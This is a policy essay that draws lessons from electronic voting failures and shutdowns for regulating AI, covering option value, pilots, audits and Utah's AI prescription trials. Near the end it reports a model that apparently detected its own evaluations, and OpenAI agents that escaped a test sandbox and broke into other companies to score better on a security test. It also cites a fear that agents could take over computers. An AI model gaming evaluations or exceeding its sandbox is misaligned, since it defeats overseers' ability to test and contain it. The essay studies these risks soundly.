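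People can also trust a system without having consented to its risks. Dutch voters who said they trusted the machines in November 2006 had not accepted the risk that someone could tamper with a sealed one, because the minister had disclosed the forensic findings only to parliament, in confidence.

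## Reversibility and the value of waiting

A government that trusts an unsound voting system, or stops a sound one, does less damage if it can correct the mistake later. Its level of caution should therefore depend partly on how easily it can reverse its decision.

But "reversible" can mean several things. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that any loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. It is more useful to ask separately whether the authorities can stop using the system, whether anyone can undo the harm it has already done, and whether the old method can take over again. A system may do well on one of these and badly on another.

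### Unused machines, missing votes and lost secrecy

Ireland could easily stop using its voting computers because it had hardly started. It tried Nedap machines in some constituencies in 2002, then bought enough for the whole country. After public concern about the system, a Commission on Electronic Voting examined it and recommended in July 2006 against using the machines until both hardware and software had changed. When the government cancelled the project in April 2009, Irish voters were still using paper, so there was no old method to restore.

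The money was harder to recover. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Termination of Major ICT Projects* puts total spending at €54.4 million by May 2009, including €41 million for the machines. Local officials had also signed storage leases, one running until 2029. According to The Irish Times' *Controversial €55m e-voting machines to be scrapped*, a recycling company eventually paid €70,267 for the 7,500 unused machines, or about €9 for each machine that had cost roughly €5,500. Ireland would have avoided most of this loss by commissioning the examination before buying the machines.

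Finland piloted electronic voting terminals in polling stations in three small municipalities at the local elections of 26 October 2008. The aim was to speed up voting, according to the Council of Europe's *Contribution by Finland* (2010). Voters inserted a smart card, typed a candidate's number and pressed "ok", then checked the candidate's details and pressed "ok" again. Some took their card out before the second "ok", and 232 people left without casting a vote.

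CITP's *Finnish Court Orders Re-Vote After E-Voting Snafu* (2009), from a technology policy centre at Princeton University, says this was about 2 per cent of voters. The figure presumably refers to people who used the terminals, since Council of Europe observers put the number of voters in the three municipalities at some 34,000. EDRi's *Finnish e-voting fiasco* (2008) pointed out that a couple of votes often decide a seat on a Finnish council. The Supreme Administrative Court annulled the results in all three municipalities, and Statistics Finland (2009) records new elections on 6 September 2009, more than ten months after the first.

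The internet voting system iVote failed at the New South Wales council elections of December 2021 because too many people used it. It had served limited groups of voters at state elections since 2011, but for the council elections the state opened it to anyone who would be outside their council area on election day. Miragliotta and Murray (2022), in *iVote, the 2021 NSW Government Elections and the Future of Internet Voting*, report that people cast 671,657 votes through it, compared with 234,401 in 2019. The electoral commission had planned and tested for over 100,000 fewer votes than it received. The server faltered twice on election day, and some voters never received the credentials they needed to vote.

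The commission then modelled how often the missing votes would have changed who won a seat. Of 122 council elections, three stood out:

| Election | Missing votes | Chance of a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Kempsey | 34 | 61% |
| Singleton | 55 | 43% |
| Shellharbour, Ward A | 54 | 7% |

If these chances are independent, there was a 79 per cent chance that at least one of the three elections had produced the wrong winners. The commission itself took the three results to the state's Supreme Court, which voided them all. The judge required only a real potential for the missing votes to change who won at least one seat in each election, not proof that anybody had won wrongly. The cost of new elections did not persuade him to let the results stand. The new elections took place on 30 July 2022. According to the NSW Electoral Commission's *Report on the conduct of the Kempsey Shire Council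 election* (2023), the council did not have to pay for its new election, and candidates could reclaim what they had lawfully spent on the first one.

A new election doesn't fully undo the harm. Miragliotta and Murray note that turnout tends to drop when an election falls outside the usual period, and some of the councillors said they might not be able to stand again. But both courts could order a remedy, because officials knew roughly how many votes were missing. Nobody had such a figure for the 2005 German election, whose result stood.

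There is no remedy for a leaked secret vote. Officials can switch off the system that leaked it and return to paper ballots, but an employer who has learned how an employee voted will still know. A new election would help little, because most people would probably vote for the same party again, so the leak would reveal their new votes too.

### Option value

When a decision cannot be undone and more information is coming, waiting has a value of its own, which economists now usually call option value. Arrow and Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry showed it independently the same year.

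Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument for a tract of wild land. If developers build on it now, nobody can restore it. If they wait, they learn how much the wild land is worth and can still build later. Write P for the later benefit of preserving the land and D for the later benefit of having developed it. Both are uncertain today, and E stands for an expected value, the average weighted by probability. The option value is then

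E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]).

The first term is the expected result for someone who learns the true values and then picks the better use. The second is the result for someone who has to choose now using averages. The difference is never negative, because a person who has learned more can still make the choice they would have made before. The difference also doesn't depend on the person disliking risk.

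There is some evidence that people reason this way. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports a laboratory study that found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect to learn more before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today.

### A worked example

Suppose a new system yields 10 in the first period. In the second, it turns out to be sound with probability 0.7 and yields another 10, or flawed with probability 0.3 and loses 40. If its operator can withdraw it when the flaw appears, it yields 0 in the second period instead of losing 40. The table gives the total over both periods.

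| Choice | If sound (0.7) | If flawed (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, withdrawal impossible | 20 | −30 | 5 |
| Deploy now, withdrawal possible | 20 | 10 | 17 |
| Wait, and discover any flaw meanwhile | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is 0 because an operator who has learned nothing faces the same odds as before. Deploying in the second period alone would give 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so it is better not to deploy.

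Waiting and learning is worth 7, more than the 5 from irreversible deployment. This ranking depends on the size of the possible loss, L. Irreversible deployment is worth 17 − 0.3L, which falls below 7 once L exceeds about 33. If the possible loss is smaller, the operator should deploy even though the decision is final.

Fisher's formula gives an option value of 7 here, the difference in value between waiting with and without learning. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, favors counting only the gain over the best immediate commitment, which is 7 − 5 = 2. The smaller number is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to pause.

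Being able to withdraw the system adds 12 to the value of deploying it, far more than waiting adds. Easy withdrawal therefore favours trying a system, and a developer who wants to avoid delay has good reason to make withdrawal practical. But the figure of 17 holds only if a flawed system does no damage before it is withdrawn. If it has already caused irreversible harm worth more than about 33, for example by leaking people's votes, waiting is again the better choice.

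A pause has no option value if examiners learn nothing during it, and it may have none if they learn only a little. Suppose a review during the pause has probability q of finding the flaw if there is one, and the operator deploys the system if the review finds nothing. Waiting is then worth 12q − 5. It has no value when q is below about 42 per cent, because the operator would do better not to deploy even after the review finds nothing. It beats irreversible deployment only when q is above 83 per cent. Those who propose a pause therefore need to say what examiners will do during it and how likely they are to find a serious fault.

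Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, similarly argues that slowing the most advanced AI is valuable only if safety research uses the extra time to reduce the risk. Gan models a developer that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without falling too far behind a rival. In the main scenario, safety research has to cut the risk of the final model about 57-fold. This takes at least 17.2 months even if the developer devotes all its computing power to safety, and the deadline allows 30 months for the whole of development. If safety research were half as productive, the same work would take more than 34 months, and the developer could not meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline. Gan bases the scenario's figures on forecasters' judgments because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

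### Faults that appear only in real use

The example assumed that operators can find a flaw while the system is switched off. Critics of pauses reply that some faults appear only when many people use a system for real purposes. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls discovering harm through use "learning by doing" and contrasts it with "lab learning", in which time and testing reveal harm without any use. In his model of learning by doing, the chance of discovering harm in the first period equals the level of adoption.

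Learning by doing favours faster adoption if adoption is reversible. Even a regulator who expects slightly more harm than good at first may gain by going ahead, because the knowledge improves the next decision. If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes an optimistic regulator slower, but it can give a pessimistic one reason to allow some use they would otherwise reject. Charlier reaches a related conclusion in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, using the example of genetically modified organisms. When only an irreversible commitment produces the information, there may be no reason to wait.

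A small trial is the natural answer, since it produces information while limiting the damage. In the worked example with irreversible harm and a flaw that appears only in use, a trial with 10 per cent of users yields 1 in the first period. If the trial reliably reveals the flaw, its expected value is 1 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 6.8, compared with 5 for full deployment and 0 for an uninformative pause. But if a trial of this size has only a 10 per cent chance of revealing the flaw, as in Gans's model, the operator should not expand afterwards, and the trial is worth only 0.5.

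So the reply works only if small trials are good at finding faults. A rehearsal with 200 ordinary voters would probably have revealed the Finnish fault without anyone losing a vote. If 2 per cent of users forget the second "ok", the chance that at least one of 200 users will forget it is about 98 per cent, although volunteers may take more care than people in a hurry.

The iVote failure is a better example for the critics. Ten years of use by limited groups could not show how the system would handle 670,000 votes, and the commission assumed too few votes in its load tests. It had no reliable forecast of demand and learned the true number only from the election itself. But a review before the election had found a risk of malfunction because the state had made no major new investment in the system since 2019. Capping registrations at the tested level would have kept demand within it.

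Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, defend such caps on theoretical grounds. In their model, a company learns about a technology both by using it more widely and as time passes. The company cannot reverse its expansion and may care less about harm than society does, and the regulator doesn't know how much it has learned. The regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by limiting how far the technology may expand in each period and adjusting that limit as evidence arrives. Slower expansion preserves the option of stopping if bad news comes later. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also find that gradual adoption is best when society learns about the risks over time. By contrast, use of iVote nearly tripled from one election to the next.

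Small trials have drawbacks too. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), by an author at an investment firm, models how companies adopt AI. In the model, a pilot beats waiting only when what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs, so high uncertainty alone does not justify one. Keeping a trial small may also protect an election's result without protecting the participants' votes, some of which went uncounted in Basel.

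### Pauses that are hard to end

Waiting has option value only if deployment is still possible afterwards. In the worked example, let s be the chance that someone can still deploy the system after the pause. Waiting with learning is then worth 7s, which is better than irreversible deployment only if s is above 71 per cent. If the possible loss exceeds about 57, deploying now has a negative value, so even a permanent pause is better. For moderate risks, however, the choice depends heavily on s.

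Ireland paid to store its electronic voting machines, which kept open the option of using them later. Storage cost about €696,000 a year in 2006, according to a minister's answer in the record of the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2006). But a usable system required more than stored machines. By 2008 officials were considering whether to modify the software and hardware and add a paper record for voters to check, and the minister gave the expense of going further as the reason for cancelling the project.

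International IDEA's *If e-voting is NOT currently being used, what is the current status* quotes a justice ministry official who said that Finland's legal provisions for electronic voting were in force only until the end of 2008, so they had expired before the court annulled the results. An expiry date makes it easy to stop a trial, but supporters then need a new law to resume it. Switzerland had political support for a restart and still lost experienced staff and all but one supplier.

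Delay can make whichever voting method is already in use harder to replace, because voters get used to it. Where voters have gone back to paper without much trouble, few people will press for another attempt at electronic voting. In Estonia, where about half of voters vote online, stopping would now disrupt far more people than it would have in 2005.

In New South Wales, several obstacles combined to keep iVote out of the 2023 state election. The electoral commission decided in 2022 not to use the system, and said that cyber security concerns about earlier elections had not driven the decision (iTnews, *NSW dumps iVote system until after 2023 state election*). InnovationAus, an Australian technology news site, reports that the supplier's software needed an upgrade. Parliament then barred all technology-assisted voting at that election except telephone voting for blind and low-vision people.

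The commission's final review concluded that internet voting might return from 2027, but only for up to 4,000 blind and low-vision voters. The state government then rejected three funding proposals, which delayed even this return, according to InnovationAus' *Budget crunch sinks NSW digital voting revival*.

Telephone voting is a fallback for these voters, but not a full replacement. The NSW Electoral Commission describes a process in which one operator registers the caller and issues a number, and a second records the vote knowing only that number. The voter still has to tell a stranger their choice and rely on them to record it. Vision Australia, which represents blind and low-vision people, objected that dropping iVote undermined their right to vote secretly and independently. A later system cannot give these voters a secret ballot in past elections, so this pause has caused some irreversible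 harm of its own.

A restart also needs new legislation. iTnews' *NSW internet voting revival needs even more legal changes* reports that the commission, in its interim review, asked for a law to prevent a system failure from invalidating results. The request is understandable for state elections, because the commission found a low probability that losing up to 5,000 votes would change the outcome. But in Kempsey's council election, 34 missing votes were enough to put the result in doubt. If such a law covered council elections, it would make internet voting easier to restart by removing the remedy Kempsey's voters received in 2022.

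## What the voting standards would require of AI systems

Courts in Finland and New South Wales could order new elections because the failure was clear. People had tried to vote and the system had not counted them. Many AI failures are harder to recognise, which limits how well four standards from the voting cases apply to AI: the operator must supply the proof, the people affected must be able to check the result, outsiders must be able to inspect the system and publish what they find, and a trial may continue only with renewed permission.

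### Proof supplied by the operator

The Swiss Federal Chancellery rejected version 2.1 of Swiss Post's system after researchers showed that its proofs were unsound. For AI, the same standard would require an operator to state what its system can safely do, keep records that would reveal a failure, and show good results before each expansion of the system's use. It would also require an authority that refuses approval when the evidence is missing.

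Utah has come fairly close to this for one narrow task. Since January 2026, patients there have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, explains that patients choose from about 190 medicines, answer a few questions and pay $4. At first, a Doctronic physician must approve each renewal in advance. Once a group of medicines has had 250 requests, physicians check the next 1,000 only after the AI has acted. After that, the system involves a clinician only when its own rules require one.

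State and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The company Doctronic could therefore gather its main evidence while serving patients. Gathering evidence this way is acceptable as long as a physician approves every renewal, but the burden of proof matters most when the company wants to drop that approval.

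The evidence so far is thin. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The company has publicly cited 97 per cent agreement and no adverse events. Both agreement rates come from the company, and they may cover different periods or cases. A physician who has seen the AI's recommendation may also be inclined to accept it. The state has started an independent review.

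An agreement rate also needs a clear denominator. In October, the Utah broadcaster KUER published figures that Doctronic had given the state. They show 2,317 refill requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. A rate of 97 per cent may therefore describe a much smaller group than everyone who asked for a refill.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents. It also acknowledged that there was not yet robust evidence of benefits and that outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. This candour is useful because people have little reason to believe a regulator that publishes only favourable figures.

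No comparable duty applies before an American company releases a general-purpose model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the federal government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reports that developers may decline to take part. In September a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework for these reviews, which was still confidential (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Dutch supplier Sdu had a similar problem in 2006, when the state kept its limit for radio signals secret. If the criteria stay confidential, the public cannot tell how demanding the standard is when a model passes.

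### Checks by the people affected

The German constitutional court held that citizens must be able to check an election without expert knowledge. The closest ruling about automated decisions is a Dutch one on SyRI ("system risk indication"). The government used this system to combine records from several public bodies and pick out people who might be committing benefit, allowance or tax fraud. Officials could then investigate them. The system targeted poor and marginalised neighbourhoods, according to a commentary on OpenGlobalRights.

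On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The court accepted that a state may use new technology against fraud if it strikes a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives, but found the legislation too opaque and too hard to verify to do so. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour. It also had no duty to tell people individually that SyRI had processed their data. The judges therefore found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report.

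The state lost because it had provided no adequate way to check whether the system's results were correct. As with the Nedap voting computers, nobody had to prove that the results were wrong.

The judgment did not specify how much of a risk model the state must disclose. The court saw a danger that SyRI discriminated against people in poorer districts, but it lacked the information about the model to establish whether this had happened. The court also did not decide whether a risk report counts as an automated decision under the European Union's data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by machine.

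The Court of Justice of the European Union has since dealt with related questions in cases about credit scores. In December 2023, in a case involving the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An agency therefore can't escape the rules by leaving the final decision to the lender. In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court ruled that a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency that scored her had used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

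With this kind of explanation, an applicant or an official can check one decision without understanding the whole model. Suppose an agency refuses someone a benefit after recording her monthly income as €2,400 when it is €1,400. She can correct the figure, and the agency can run the system again. If the decision changes, the mistake mattered. The check works for a large neural network as well as for a simple table of rules, as long as the agency has kept the version of the system it used and the data it entered.

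But the system could be unfair even if her data is accurate. If the model flags people in her district twice as often as people with similar records elsewhere, she cannot tell from her own file. Someone has to compare many decisions, which requires statistics and access to other people's data. These two checks resemble individual and universal verifiability in voting, and public decisions need both for much the same reason. People can check their own files, but experts will usually have to compare the decisions.

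An agency could meet this standard today for decisions about benefits, visas or bail if it told people that it had used an AI system, showed them the data and gave a human official the power to change the result. The state's fear that fraudsters would learn to avoid detection might justify keeping some indicators secret, but it would not justify hiding from people that the system had processed their data.

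The standard makes much less sense for the release of a general-purpose model. A release affects users and the people they harm, such as the owner of a computer attacked with the model's help. That owner never saw the exchange with the model and has no decision to appeal. Here the public has to rely on inspectors, so it matters a great deal what inspectors are allowed to see and disclose.

### Independent inspection and the right to publish

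Swiss law requires operators to publish the code of their voting systems and lets anyone publish the flaws they find. Outsiders usually have less freedom to examine the leading commercial AI models. They can send questions through an account that the company can close, or they can sign a contract that determines what they may see and report.

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must have demonstrated technical expertise. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published in redacted form. Neither the auditor nor the developer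 may have a financial interest in the other. The public gets only a "high-level summary", which the developer must post within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

The auditor will therefore see things that no volunteer could, but the company controls most of what everyone else learns. The Swiss cryptographers, by contrast, had no privileged access to Scytl's or Swiss Post's internal records, but they could tell the public exactly what was wrong.

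The scope of the audit is another weakness. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. An auditor can therefore check whether a company followed its framework, but a company with a weak framework could still pass. The Dutch testing institute TNO had a similar task when it tested the Nedap voting machine, which passed because the requirements did not cover deliberate attack.

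Six companies may have auditors sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their safety controls in place, so an auditor who starts on time may at first have few standards to audit against.

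A legislature could give auditors a right to publish their full findings after a short period for repairs. Companies would object that some findings are dangerous. A researcher who discovers how to make a model help with a serious crime should not publish the method while it still works, and the researchers who broke the Estonian identity cards withheld theirs for a time. But this danger justifies delaying only the details of an attack, because an auditor can usually reveal that a safeguard fails, and how seriously, without giving instructions.

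Even a full right to publish would not reproduce the Swiss result, because AI models are much harder to read than voting software. The cryptographers studied sVote's code and worked out what it would do. A large AI model consists mainly of billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can work out from them how the model will respond to every request. Inspectors therefore depend heavily on testing the model. Publishing the numbers lets outsiders run any test they like, but it also lets anyone remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the files back.

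Testing is less informative if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a document describing the model's tests and risks, reported signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). The altered voting program that Dutch campaigners wrote in 2006 also detected tests, by tracking how many people had voted, and counted votes correctly during them. The campaigners wrote that instruction deliberately, but a model can pick up such a tendency in training without anyone intending it.

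If a model can recognise when it is being tested, a good result can be much weaker evidence that it is safe. In the earlier example, passing a test that exposes a serious flaw nine times in ten lowered the chance of a flaw from 50 to about 9 per cent. If a flawed model recognises half of all tests and behaves well in those, the test exposes the flaw only 45 per cent of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 35 per cent. These numbers are invented, and signs of awareness don't prove that a model is hiding anything. But a developer who relies on good test results also has to show that the model would act the same way in ordinary use.

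Testers can make their tests resemble real work and compare the results with records of actual use. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. None of these methods yet gives the assurance that auditors get from checking a sound cryptographic proof, which passes or fails whether or not the voting server can detect an audit. So for the most capable models, a law could meet the legal half of this standard, but the technical half still needs research.

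### Limited trials with renewed permission

Swiss cantons need a temporary licence to offer online voting, and federal law caps the share of voters who may use it. Utah has applied similar rules to an AI system that prescribes new medicines. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering acne treatment to adults in the state through an app. Patients answer questions and scan their faces from five angles, and the AI may then prescribe a cream or gel from an approved list.

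ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. This lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. This lasts at least eight weeks.
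3. After that, physicians review a sample of prescriptions, as well as every case in which the AI referred a patient to a human or the patient had a side effect.

For the last stage, ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly samples, but ABC News and the state both report a monthly sample of 10 per cent, which the state calls a minimum.

To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and that every prescription then goes back to a physician for review. The agreement lasts 12 months. The state may extend it twice, for a year each, and may end it at any time.

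Utah's arrangement is better than the Swiss one in one respect, because it names in advance an event that automatically removes the AI's independence. When Basel-Stadt could not open its ballot box, the other cantons had no predetermined outcome that would have made them stop. Utah also has a working fallback because the physicians are already there. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with Nolla, also forbids the company to exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service.

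The stages are too small to rule out rare harm. If the AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61 per cent chance of no such mistake among the first 500 patients. The state would need about 3,000 patients for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A system could also pass the first stage's agreement threshold by luck. If physicians would agree with it 91 per cent of the time in the long run, it would have about a one in ten chance of reaching 95 per cent in 100 cases.

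These gaps are tolerable for acne creams, because few mistakes with them could do lasting damage. The thresholds are harder to explain. Legion Health, another company in the programme, renews existing prescriptions and must reach more than 98 per cent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The state regards starting a new treatment as the greater clinical responsibility, yet requires less agreement for it. Legion's patients may be at greater risk, since its AI has to detect signs of suicidality and mania, but an operator should not have to guess how a regulator sets the evidence threshold.

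In a letter of 20 April 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The state refused the next day, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still reviewed every refill, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care.

This was a good reason at the time, because a suspension would have removed little risk and stopped the collection of evidence. The same reason would not hold in a later phase, when physicians see only a sample. The state has also tightened the agreement. Doctronic was due to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 in each group of medicines. The state also removed two medicines, butalbital and flecainide, from the list.

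Federal law may complicate these trials. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She also asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review, a question that a well-designed trial does not resolve.

Limited release works differently when the system has no single task. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Only selected organisations were given access, to secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same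 class for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

The restriction gave defenders a head start of about two months, which is valuable even if nobody learns anything new about the model. It was less useful as a trial, because organisations protecting their software will use a model differently from the public, some of whom want to break into that software. Good experience with the first group is therefore limited evidence about the second. The wider release also involved a different model with new safeguards.

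Passing risky requests to a weaker model resembles the partial stop that Estonia could have made in 2017. But Estonian officials knew exactly which identity cards were faulty, while Anthropic's safeguard has to detect a dangerous request from its wording and context, and an attacker can disguise one.

The biggest difference from Utah and Switzerland is that Anthropic decided for itself when to restrict and widen access, without needing a public authority to renew its permission. A state could require such renewal for models that run on a company's own servers, where the company can limit the number of users and switch the service off. A cap on use cannot be enforced for models that anyone can download, so permission would have to come before publication.

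### The missing definition of a correct result

A vote count is correct if each candidate's total equals the number of valid ballots cast for that candidate. Because this definition is exact, cryptographers can state precisely what a proof has to establish.

The definition leaves some election questions open, such as whether someone put pressure on a voter or what to do with an unclear mark on a paper ballot. But once officials know which votes are valid, people who disagree about everything else should arrive at the same total.

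Nobody can write such a definition for a general-purpose model. An explanation of how door locks fail may help both a locksmith and a burglar. A report can be summarised well in many ways, and the best summary depends on what the reader already knows. A developer can write rules for the model's behaviour, but they will contain words such as "harmful" or "honest", which people have to interpret. The developer cannot prove that the model is correct in general without an agreed definition of correctness.

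This weakens all four standards. An operator has to rely on substitutes for correctness, such as agreement with physicians, who are sometimes wrong. A person can contest a bad answer but may not be able to show that it was an error. Inspectors can refute a narrow claim, such as that a model never reveals a certain kind of information, with one example. One example cannot refute the claim that a model is safe enough, because everyone expects some mistakes and the dispute is about how many and how serious. A trial can measure those mistakes only after somebody has decided what to count.

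Some narrow uses come much closer to voting:

| Use of AI | What anyone can check exactly | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Writing mathematical proofs for a checking program | Whether every step follows | Whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem |
| Calculating a benefit | Whether the amount follows from the recorded facts and the legal formula | Whether the facts are true and complete |
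| Renewing a prescription | Whether a prescription exists, the medicine is on the list and the dose is unchanged | Whether the medicine still suits the patient |
| Prescribing for acne | Whether the medicine is on the approved list | Whether the patient has acne, and how severe it is |
| Flagging possible fraud | Whether the system applied its stated indicators | How much suspicion justifies an investigation |

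Utah uses this difference by requiring fixed rules around the AI, which, for example, stop Nolla's system from prescribing any oral medicine or treating anyone under 18. Ordinary software can enforce such limits, and an inspector can test them thoroughly without understanding the AI. But a rule can still fail if it receives wrong information. Nolla's system must not treat severe acne, but if the AI itself judges severity from photographs and underestimates a severe case, the rule will not block treatment, even if the software enforcing it works perfectly.

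Investigators who check only the people a fraud detection system flags can count its false alarms, but they cannot tell how much fraud it misses or whether the people it ignores break the rules just as often. Investigating a random sample as well would let them estimate both, but it would mean investigating some people who are not suspected of anything.

Operators often do not need AI for tasks where a correct result has an exact definition. An ordinary program can calculate a benefit from a legal formula, and its operator can show people each step. Mathematical proofs are an exception, because finding one can be extremely hard even when checking it is routine. In medicine and public administration, operators mostly want AI for the part of the task that requires judgement, which is the part hardest to check under the voting standards.

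## Whether the voting cases support slowing AI

AI systems that make judgements are harder to check than a vote count, so the reasons for stopping voting computers may apply even more strongly to AI. But going back to paper was cheap and easy to enforce, while slowing AI may be expensive and hard to enforce.

### The argument in premises

The argument from the voting cases has three premises:

1. Democracies stopped using a useful technology because nobody could show that it was safe.
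2. They did not wait for proof that it had caused harm.
3. High-stakes AI shares the features that justified their decisions.

The voting cases help to show that slowing high-stakes AI is reasonable. To conclude that it is also feasible, one must assume that a government could stop an AI system about as cheaply and reliably as the Dutch went back to paper.

This argument is a reconstruction. Several writers have looked for precedents for slowing AI, but the main lists leave out electronic voting. In the essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects technologies that people delayed or gave up. For example, states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered, and England did without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas thinks people underestimate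 how common such restraint is because they rarely hear about weapons that nobody built. His longer list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need much more analysis.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that the economic forces behind new technology are weaker than people assume. She gives examples of valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns have held back, including nuclear energy, human cloning and some early genetic engineering, which researchers themselves paused. Even without such concerns, eleven years passed between Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin's effect in 1928 and the first serious attempt to make a drug from it.

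Electronic voting would be a weak addition to these lists as evidence that people can resist large rewards. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone gave up substantial value to avoid harm that would mostly have affected others. One of its cases is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. By comparison, voting computers saved officials only some staff and a few hours of counting.

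Maas names several features that seem to have helped past restraint and that AI lacks or has only weakly: a long development path with no profitable uses along the way, a single institution in control, and public aversion. The Dutch government withdrew voting computers that were already useful and that most voters liked, so restraint doesn't always need public aversion or an unfinished product. But the Dutch state had firm control over how elections were run, and no single institution has that kind of control over AI.

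### What the voting decisions had in common

Some democracies stopped electronic voting, for related reasons. The explanation that nobody could show the technology was safe fits the Netherlands well. It fits Germany less well, because the court objected that citizens could not check the machines and never decided whether they were secure. Norway stopped mainly because politicians disagreed about secrecy, and Estonia did not stop.

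The premise about harm is sound, since none of these countries had proof of fraud. But the Dutch decision was justified because the state could not tell whether fraud had already happened and because voters had a tolerable alternative. The same reasoning applies to an AI system only if the state cannot tell whether the system has already caused harm and people have a tolerable alternative to it.

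The Dutch campaigners never had evidence of actual misconduct, but such evidence already exists for the most capable AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a security test. OpenAI paused its training in response.

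The damage was small, and the argument for slowing AI depends on what a stronger system might do. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he fears a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months. That forecast is harder to test than the Dutch campaigners' claim that someone could rig a voting machine, which they proved by rigging one.

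### Five circumstances that made stopping easy

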